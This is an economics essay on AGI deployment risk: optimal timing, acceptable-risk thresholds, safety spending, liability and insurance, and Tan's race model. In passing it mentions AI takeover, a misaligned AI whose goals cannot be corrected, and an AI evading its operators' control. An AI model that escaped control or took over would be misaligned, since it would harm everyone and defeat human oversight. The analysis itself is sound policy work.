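If the risk from AI falls as safety research continues, the planner has to decide how long to wait. Damon Binder considered this choice in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Let m be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and let p(t) be the chance that AI causes extinction if the planner deploys it at time t. Humanity's chance of surviving both is e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)), which is highest when

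−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = m

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in safety from waiting a little longer, and the right-hand side is the danger of waiting. Suppose research reduces p by about a tenth each year. The planner should then deploy when p has fallen to about 1% if m is 0.1%, or to about 5% if m is 0.5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

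People who care only about those now alive should accept much more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that AI far more capable than humans could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone immediately is x, deploying it raises life expectancy when

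(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The 97% limit depends on the size of the gain. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting at 3% a year would lower the limit from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away.

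Ordinary deaths also strengthen the case for deploying sooner. About 2.5% of people die each year in this model, so if research reduces p by a tenth a year, people now alive do best to deploy when p falls to about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, they would wait nine or ten years. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival and faces a background risk of 0.1% a year would wait about 39 years, even if they agreed with people now alive on every fact about AI.

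Bostrom also considers the case where safety research speeds up once the final system exists and researchers can study it. He finds that it is then often best to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse, for example by driving the work underground or towards less careful developers.

Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighed the gain in safety. In the best case, which assumed low risk aversion, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3%. His original results for longer pauses are less reliable because, as he reported in 2025, an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

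### Do future people count?

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who do not yet exist. A simple extension of his first calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if humanity survives, future people will live F years for each person alive today, whether or not anyone deploys the AI. Extinction would destroy those years too, and the largest acceptable risk becomes

1,360 / (1,400 + F)

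The limit falls from 97% to 12% when F is 10,000, and to 0.14% when F is one million. These limits would rise if AI also gave future people longer or better lives, as in Jones's example of a planner who accepts a 50% risk.

If future people don't count and all that matters is the total years that people now alive can expect to live, it would be right to kill 96% of today's population for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept this, so a rule that only adds up life-years needs a further limit on what a planner may do to people without their consent.

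### Which probability?

A planner has to compare these limits with an estimate of the risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner list individual estimates ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5%, including about three percentage points from AI.

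Many such figures describe the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by some date, which includes the chance that nobody builds it. A planner needs the chance of catastrophe if they do deploy it, and this can be much higher. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with four steps, each with a probability of 50%: powerful AI arrives, it takes over, it is misaligned from the start, or, if it is not, nobody can correct its goals when they later go wrong. The overall chance of doom is

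0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 19%

but once AI has arrived and taken over, the chance is 75%. Someone who compared 19% with a limit of 29% would approve a takeover that they themselves thought would probably end in disaster.

The survey's range of 5% to 10% starts just above Jones's limit of 4.9% for a γ of 2, and is well below his limit of 29% with longer lives. If someone shares his other assumptions and accepts the survey figures as the risk of deployment, the decision depends on whether AI would greatly extend people's lives.

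### How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

A planner who expects AI to arrive anyway can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the $10 million value that US agencies typically place on a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger would come within two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

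The 5% figure is based on the assumption that the money removes the whole risk. In the main case of Jones's model, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Even with no weight given to future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best if, for example, the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

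These shares look too high on the model's own assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would lower the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of sacrifice as one. With all ten years counted, the same assumptions give the following results.

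| Chance of extinction without spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | About 8% |
| 10% | About 16% |

With this correction, spending is worth the money once the risk reaches about 2.4%. The researchers' median estimate of 5% or 10% would still justify an enormous programme. At 1%, spending would be justified only if we found safety measures that work better than the model assumes.

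Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risks without counting future generations at all. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $50 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance that they all die by just 1 in 68,000. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Taxpayers could support much more than that for their own safety alone. The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes.

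### A planner without rivals

None of these limits predicts what companies or governments will do, because they are calculated for a planner who bears everyone's losses, can stop at the best moment, and knows that nobody else will deploy instead. A comment in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* records that Carl Shulman made this criticism of an early version of Aschenbrenner's work. He objected that it treated policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world.

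Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the actual decision, perhaps under pressure from competitors. They suspect that these people fear existential risk much less than most people do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger also depends on how market structure, resources and institutions affect developers' choices between speed and safety.

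## Why can deployment pay for a firm when it costs society, and can liability or insurance close the gap?

A firm that deploys a dangerous technology may keep the gains from success while other people bear most of the loss from failure. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. If it is large enough, deployment can have positive value for the firm but negative value for society. The usual remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause, but a firm can pay only what it owns, and the worst disasters may leave nobody alive to collect compensation.

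### One technology, four values

The example technology is worth −20 to a deployer that would itself lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Its value depends heavily on how much of the loss we count.

| Whose gains and losses count | Loss counted if there is a catastrophe | Value of deploying |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that bears none of the catastrophe's cost | 0 | 90 − 0 − 10 = **+80** |
| A firm that can lose only its assets of 50 | 50 | 90 − 5 − 10 = **+75** |
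| A deploying party that suffers its own loss | 1,000 | 90 − 100 − 10 = **−20** |
| Both exposed parties together | 2,000 | 90 − 200 − 10 = **−120** |

Every row has the same expected prize of 90 and the same investment of 10. A firm that could lose everything it owns is on average only 5 units worse off than one that bears no loss, because it has a one-in-ten chance of losing 50. Other people bear an expected loss of 195, the difference between +75 and −120.

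The break-even probabilities are even further apart. The two parties together break even at a safety level of about 0.957, but the firm with assets of 50 gains from deploying at any level above 0.4.

The −120 excludes any benefit to people outside the firm when the technology works. Customers usually benefit, and Nordhaus once estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations. If the prize of 100 were 2% of the total benefit, deployment would be worth about +4,300 to everyone together. Benefits to outsiders of about 133 would raise the −120 to zero. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused but kept only a small part of the benefit could therefore hold back a technology worth having.

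### A firm cannot lose more than it has

Limited liability is the legal rule that a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It encourages people to invest in risky businesses, but it also means that a company may be "judgment-proof", or unable to pay in full for harm that a court finds it caused. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 has the same incentive to prevent an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as one that causes $30,000.

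If a firm has assets A and a catastrophe would do harm L, its expected cost is

(1 − π) × the smaller of A and L

Once L exceeds A, a larger disaster adds nothing to this cost. The firm with assets of 50 values deployment at +75 whether the catastrophe would cost other people 2,000 or 2 million.

Limited liability also discourages firms from spending on safety. Suppose a programme costing 20 would raise the example technology's safety level from 0.90 to 0.95. It would be worth 105 to the two exposed parties together, since it makes the prize of 100 more likely and the loss of 2,000 less likely. It would be worth only 7.5 to the firm with assets of 50, so the firm will not buy it.

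Shavell found that the legal rule matters too. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Consider a firm with assets of 200, and suppose that the law treats the safety programme as the proper level of care:

- **Strict liability:** the programme lowers the firm's value from 60 to 55, because it costs 20 and the firm remains liable if something goes wrong. The firm skips it.
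- **Negligence:** the programme raises the firm's value from 60 to 65, because a careful firm owes nothing. The firm buys it.

So a negligence rule can make a firm take more care even if it could not pay in full, but it also lets the firm deploy without paying for the remaining danger. Even with the programme, the technology is worth −35 to the two parties together, yet the firm would still deploy it.

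Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, compares limited liability to a free put option, which is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price however little it is worth. The incentive to gamble is strongest for a firm close to insolvency, because its owners keep the gains if the gamble succeeds and have almost nothing left to lose if it fails.

The people who run a firm differ from the firm itself because a catastrophe could kill them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. For an executive who counts their own death as a loss, the value of deployment is closer to the −20 row of the table than to the +75 row. But even an executive who is very afraid of dying has only one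 life to lose, so self-interest alone will not bring that value down to −120.

### What a share price can contain

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

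The filing presents these dangers mainly as risks to the business, because its purpose is to inform investors about risks to their money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that managing safety risks poorly could damage the company's brand, finances and results. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports another warning, that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could hurt the whole industry's reputation. That gives each firm some financial interest in its rivals' safety, but only to the extent that a rival's accident would lose it customers or bring stricter rules.

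Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value was likely to exceed $1 trillion. A $1 trillion loss would be about 0.03% of the $3,400 trillion value that Shulman and Thornley's calculation puts on all American lives. A court could collect even less, because much of a company's market value depends on expected future profits, which a disaster would destroy. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

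A share price may not reflect the risk of extinction at all. Suppose an investor expects a share to be worth S if humanity survives and a bond to be worth B, and puts the probability of extinction at p. The two investments are then worth

(1 − p) × S and (1 − p) × B

and p makes no difference to which is larger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes this point more bluntly: if the company kills everyone, its stock and its bonds will perform identically. A smaller accident would affect the share price, because it could ruin the company and leave its investors alive to regret it. A high share price is therefore some evidence that investors do not expect a ruinous lawsuit, but hardly any evidence that they think the technology is safe for humanity.

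Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the resulting duty of its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty allows the directors to act on society's −120 instead of the firm's +75, but does not specify how much weight to give each.

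### Why insurers struggle when everyone loses at once

If a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm it might do, an insurer could promise to pay the rest. This works well for car accidents because they mostly happen independently. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a £100 claim, expects to pay £10,000. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely be more than about £13,000, so a modest reserve is enough. If one event would trigger every claim, the expected total is still £10,000, but there is a 1% chance of owing £1 million. The insurer would need almost £1 million in reserve to keep its promise, and it would have to pay investors for the use of that money.

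Gollier adds several practical difficulties. Inspecting thousands of claims at once is slow and expensive. Many people own no shares in insurance companies, and those who do tend to invest in their own country, so fewer people share the risk than the theory assumes. Each of them therefore bears more of it, which can raise insurance prices considerably.

Insurers also charge more when they do not know the odds. Gollier describes an experiment in which 78 French underwriters priced two risks with the same expected loss. The first had a 0.2% chance of a loss, while the second was equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 0.3% chance. For a loss of £1 million, the average markups imply premiums of about £2,700 for the first and £3,560 for the second. Customers may still buy the insurance, since they may also dislike unclear odds and pay more to avoid them. Gollier suspects that underwriters are more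 cautious than their customers because companies punish them for charging too little but seldom notice when they charge too much.

AI losses can also be correlated because thousands of businesses may use the same underlying model, so one fault affects them all at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, shows in a mathematical model that adding more AI agents does not dilute this shared risk. An insurer cannot diversify by signing up more customers if they all depend on the same AI model. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so it shows how the problem arises but does not estimate its size. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one AI model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove a shared risk that is irreversible once it occurs.

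### What insurers cover now

Many American insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions, including one that removes cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI.

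State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to a news report repeated in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve, however. AIG had sought permission for exclusions but had "no plans to implement them at this time", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

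Insurers also sell policies specifically for AI, but Bloomberg Law points out gaps in them. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could include many of the most advanced models. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded the new risk and later built a separate market for it. The comparison is encouraging for moderate losses, such as a faulty agent making unauthorised payments, but less so for a catastrophe, because insurers cannot learn from repeated claims if the first one ruins them.

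Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given some unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses.

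### Asking underwriters to price imaginary disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using insurers' skills to assess possible AI catastrophes, even where nobody sells insurance against them. One team would write detailed stories of such catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process regularly.

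The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario gives the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, so underwriters can work out which buildings and workers are at risk.

Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which catastrophes occur at random and each does a random amount of damage. An analyst who relies only on history will set the expected loss from any catastrophe that has never happened to zero. But a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage would add $1 billion a year to the expected loss.

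In their model, possible catastrophes are unimagined, imagined or already observed, and writing scenarios moves some from the first group to the second. They recommend keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters and giving each scenario enough detail to show what could interrupt it. They also expect writing scenarios to correct excessive fear, because a vague danger may look less likely once someone spells out every step.

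These estimates could go into an NPV calculation, but nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe against past cases, as an underwriter can when pricing flood insurance. The process is more likely to identify more dangers than to establish how probable any one of them is.

### What the law says about harm from AI

In the United States, liability for harm from AI depends mostly on general tort law, the state-by-state rules under which people can sue for injuries. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post by the law professor Gabriel Weil, identifies two main shortcomings. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) only in limited circumstances.

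Some plaintiffs may not have to prove negligence if they treat AI as a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed. Laws aimed at catastrophic risk have focused on disclosure. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the largest fine for one violation is a thousandth of the damage threshold.

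The European Union has gone further on ordinary product claims. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Neither the American nor the European rules solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company still cannot pay more in damages than it has.

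### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating the development of advanced AI the same way. Victims would then not have to prove what a careful developer should have done, which is very hard when nobody fully understands the technology. In the example, strict liability would lower the deploying firm's value from +80 to +75 if the firm had taken proper care, but the other 195 of expected loss would still fall on other people.

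Compulsory insurance could in principle close the whole gap. The fair premium for full cover against a loss of 2,000 would be 200, which would turn the firm's +80 into −120. The firm would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would pay 200 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

Shavell identified a serious weakness in requiring firms to insure. If insurers cannot tell how careful a firm is, the premium will not reward care, and the firm will no longer be risking its own assets. In the example, the safety programme that was worth 7.5 to the uninsured firm would be worth only 5 to a fully insured one. The requirement would stop some bad projects but make the others more dangerous. If insurers can observe care, they may do better than the firm would on its own. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives fire insurance as an example. A homeowner ignores the protection that a fire-resistant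 house gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street has a reason to pay for fireproofing.

Insurers may also be unwilling to sell full cover. If the market could supply only 500 of cover, the firm would pay a premium of 50 and still risk its own assets, but deployment would be worth +25 to it. Requiring only as much cover as insurers can supply may therefore leave a harmful project profitable.

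A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can exclude firms that should operate. In an earlier paper, he gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A company that can pay the $100,000 might be well worth having, even if it could never pay for the full damage.

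### Punitive damages for near misses

The gap is largest for disasters so severe that no court could compensate the victims. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making firms pay for this risk before such a disaster happens, through punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that came close to being much worse.

Let N be the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Let C be the compensation due in a particular case, and C_T the total compensation that the developer could have expected to pay for smaller accidents. In its simplest form, a formula with the properties that Weil describes is

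punitive damages = N × C / C_T

Averaged over all possible accidents, the developer then expects to pay N in punitive damages. In the example, N is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a smaller accident that causes damage of 10, so C_T is 2. If it happens, the developer pays punitive damages of 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000. At a 20% chance, that costs the developer 200 on average, which equals the expected loss it would otherwise have ignored.

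This rewards safety work that reduces the risk of catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that measures that reduce N lower the firm's expected payment even if they do nothing about smaller accidents. Preventing only small accidents does not lower it. For example, if the firm cut the chance of a small accident to 2% without making a catastrophe less likely, C_T would fall to 0.2 and the award would rise to 10,000, leaving the expected payment at 200.

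A firm could still avoid damages by preventing all the small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk in place. Weil accepts this objection and proposes much larger awards for accidents closely tied to the uninsurable risk, so that preventing them also tends to reduce that risk. An AI that evaded its operators' control would bring a large award, while one that gave bad tax advice would not. This helps, but it does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without any earlier accident.

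The judgment-proof problem also recurs on a smaller scale. A firm with assets of 50 cannot pay an award of 1,000, so its expected cost from the small accident is about 10, not 200. Weil therefore combines the idea with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). An insurer could more easily pay this award than pay for the catastrophe itself, since the economy would still be functioning. But some states, including California and New York, restrict insurance against punitive damages.

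The proposal would probably need new legislation. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Courts would also have to estimate N, and experts' estimates of it can differ by a factor of hundreds. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1% instead of 10%, the award would fall from 1,000 to 100.

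People who favour liability for AI disagree about how much it can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until better regulation arrives. Weil replied, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. He is right about the incentive, and liability doesn't require a regulator to know in advance which precautions work. But there may never be a case to bring over a risk that might give no warning.

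### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from unlimited claims. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 required insurance and capped liability. Congress has renewed it several times, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065.

The operator of a large reactor site must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is roughly $16 billion. Victims cannot claim more than this from the industry, although the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation.

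The shared layer makes far more money available than any one insurer would offer, and gives each company a reason to care about safety at the others. But the industry's liability is capped at $16 billion, however large the accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion.

Economists have estimated the cap's value to the industry as the expected harm above the limit. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

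These estimates depend on the rarest accidents. If the fat tail that Sornette and colleagues found in nuclear losses extends to a worst possible loss of $1 trillion, a $16 billion limit covers only about 27% of the average loss. If it extends to $100 trillion, the limit covers about 7%. Their data include damage to the plants themselves, so these shares are only a rough guide to liability, but they show how a subsidy that looks trivial under one assumption about the tail can be most of the expected cost under another.

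### Charging for the risk in advance

A government could act as insurer of last resort, covering losses above what private companies can bear, as the US government has done for terrorism insurance since 2002. Gollier thinks this is necessary for natural catastrophes and terrorism because a state can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years of taxes. He adds that the state must set the terms beforehand, because people who expect a rescue anyway will not buy insurance, which will then force the government to rescue them.

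A government guarantee for a dangerous technology would correct the firm's incentives if the firm paid a fee equal to the expected loss. A free guarantee would compensate victims but leave the firm's value at +75 or higher. In a catastrophe that destroyed the state or killed everyone, the government could not pay claims either, and the fee would be simply a tax on risk.

Banking offers a precedent for such a tax. After the 2008 financial crisis, Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson argued that a bank does extra harm if it runs short of capital when the whole system is short, because healthy banks cannot then take over its lending. They proposed charging each bank for its expected contribution to that shortfall, on top of the expected cost of any government guarantee of its debts:

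systemic charge = probability of a crisis × cost to the economy per dollar of shortfall × the bank's expected shortfall in a crisis

If the yearly probability of a crisis were 2%, a bank's expected shortfall were $10 billion, and each dollar of shortfall cost the economy $2, the bank would pay a tax of $400 million a year. Regulators have not adopted this tax, but they require the largest banks to hold extra capital, which has a similar aim.

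In the running example, the right charge is 195, the part of the expected loss that the firm's own assets would not cover. It would lower the firm's value from +75 to −120. The firm would have to pay the charge before deploying, so it could not avoid it by going bankrupt afterwards, and it could not deploy if it could not raise the money.

The banking charge is much easier to calculate than one for AI. Acharya and his co-authors estimated each bank's exposure from its share returns on the market's worst days, and these estimates helped predict which banks lost most in the crisis. Regulators have no comparable data for estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe, and a single developer might cause all of it. A regulator would need its own estimates of π and D. A charge intended to stop a race would also have to apply to rivals in other countries.

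A regulator with good estimates could forbid any deployment with a negative social value. The charge has an advantage when the firm knows more about the benefits than the regulator does. If the prize were worth 300, the firm would pay the 195 and still expect a gain of 60, and the two exposed parties together would also come out 60 ahead.

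## Why would anyone deploy when their own calculation comes out negative?

A party that would suffer a catastrophe in full may still do better by deploying if a rival would otherwise deploy and cause the same catastrophe. Holding back would give up the prize without removing the danger. In the running example, deploying first is worth −20 to a party, while letting its rival deploy first is worth −100.

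### Leader and follower

David Tan, a finance researcher at the American University of the Middle East and Macquarie University, published a model of this situation in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It builds on real options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as an option that its owner can use now or keep for later. Waiting is worth more when the outcome is uncertain, because it gives the investor time to learn. In a race, waiting also creates the risk that a rival may win first, but some rivals may still hold back. Tan cites the economist Helen Weeds, who compared them to marathon runners pacing one another and putting off the final sprint.

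In those older models, waiting also protects the follower, who loses nothing if the leader's project fails. Tan asked what happens if the leader's failure ruins them both.

His model has two players, which he thinks of as the United States and China, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It makes these assumptions:

- Both players are risk-neutral.
- The race ends when one of them deploys. That player, the leader, pays the investment I, and the follower pays nothing.
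- Deployment is safe with probability π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast the research makes progress. Each extra year helps less than the last.
- If deployment is safe, the follower gets a share S of the prize V and the leader gets the rest. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because he thinks the first country with AGI would dominate the other.
- If deployment is not safe, each player loses D.

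The payoffs are therefore

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

With the example's numbers, the leader gets 90 − 100 − 10 = −20 and the follower gets 0 − 100 = −100.

Tan also lets V vary randomly over time, as models of share prices do, but this doesn't affect his results. He compares the payoffs at a single moment, so the model shows when leading is better than following but not the best time to deploy. He leaves that question to later research.

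### Where the catastrophe drops out

A player who expects the rival to deploy has to choose between these two payoffs. Subtracting one from the other gives

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels. In the example, the advantage of leading is 90 − 10 = 80, and it would still be 80 if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

A firm that would lose nothing in a catastrophe also values deployment at +80, so it has the same incentive to deploy as Tan's player, which the catastrophe could destroy. The firm ignores the loss because other people would suffer it, while Tan's player does so because it would suffer the loss whether or not it deployed.

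The −20 is measured against a world in which nobody deploys, and the +80 against one in which the rival deploys. A player who acts on the +80 has done the arithmetic correctly but may be wrong about what the rival will do.

The American atomic bomb project shows how much that belief matters. In 1942, physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the oceans. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes Arthur Compton's recollection that he thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity. By Tan's reasoning, giving up the bomb would not have removed the danger if Germany was about to build one, since a German bomb could have ignited the oceans too. But Germany was not about to build one. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star,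 and Polborn counts this dislike among the reasons Hitler did not pursue a bomb.

### Three thresholds

Setting the advantage of leading to zero gives the preemption threshold, the prize value above which leading pays better than letting the rival lead:

I / ((1 − 2S)π) = 10 / 0.9 ≈ 11

Setting the leader's own payoff to zero gives the prize at which deployment breaks even for the leader:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π) = 110 / 0.9 ≈ 122

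The social planner, who counts both players' losses, does not mind how they share the prize, so S disappears from the planner's threshold:

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π = 210 / 0.9 ≈ 233

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the suicide region. In the example, it runs from 11 to 122, so the prize of 100 is well inside it. Even a prize of 12, barely more than the investment, would start a race, because leading would be worth −99.2 and following −100. Each player would then be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000.

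Only the investment keeps the preemption threshold above zero. If a player has already spent most of that money when it decides whether to deploy, as AI developers probably will have, an even smaller prize is enough for it to deploy.

The same three tests can set a minimum level of safety instead of a minimum prize. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that ten years of research would bring the safety level to 0.9.

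| Test | Smallest prize, if π = 0.9 | Lowest safety level, if V = 100 | Years of safety research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 11 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Leading is better than nobody deploying | 122 | 0.918 | 10.9 |
| The two players gain overall | 233 | 0.957 | 13.7 |

After ten years, the technology is less than a year of research away from being worth deploying for the leader, and less than four years away for both players together. But each player has preferred leading to following for the past nine and a half years, starting when the technology was 90% likely to cause a catastrophe.

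Tan's paper contains two slips in the algebra for the suicide region. It gives the width of the region as the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold, which would be a negative number. The width is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold. When S is zero, this is

(1 − π)D / π = 100 / 0.9 ≈ 111

The paper's condition for the region to exist also contains V, although whether there is a gap between two thresholds cannot depend on the size of one particular prize. For S below one half, the correct condition is

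D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the follower gets nothing, any D above zero is enough to create a suicide region. With S at zero, the paper's condition instead tests whether a given prize is too small for the leader to break even, which for a prize of 100 requires D to be above 800. If D were 500, deploying for a prize of 100 would be worth +30 to the leader, but there would still be a suicide region for prizes between 11 and 67. Tan's main conclusions still hold after the slips are corrected.

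### Would a bigger catastrophe stop the race?

If D doubles to 2,000, the preemption threshold stays at 11 but the break-even threshold rises from 122 to 233, so the suicide region becomes twice as wide. With a prize of 100, leading is now worth −120 and following −200, so leading is still better by 80.

Tan describes this as a race that higher risk fails to deter, which is accurate if "risk" means the size of the loss. A larger loss doesn't change which prizes the players will race for, but it means that for more of those prizes, the race has a negative value even for the winner.

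Some people expect that "warning shots", or smaller disasters, would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a market crash caused by a trading system, an AI system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and the use of AI to make a new pathogen. Such an event might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the preemption threshold. Tan therefore concludes that a warning shot would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability or sharing the prize.

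A real accident would probably also make the players less confident about safety, but lowering π changes the threshold only slightly. If both players lowered their estimate of π from 0.9 to 0.5, leading would be worth −460 and following −500, so they would still race. They would stop only if they thought the chance of safe deployment was below 10%.

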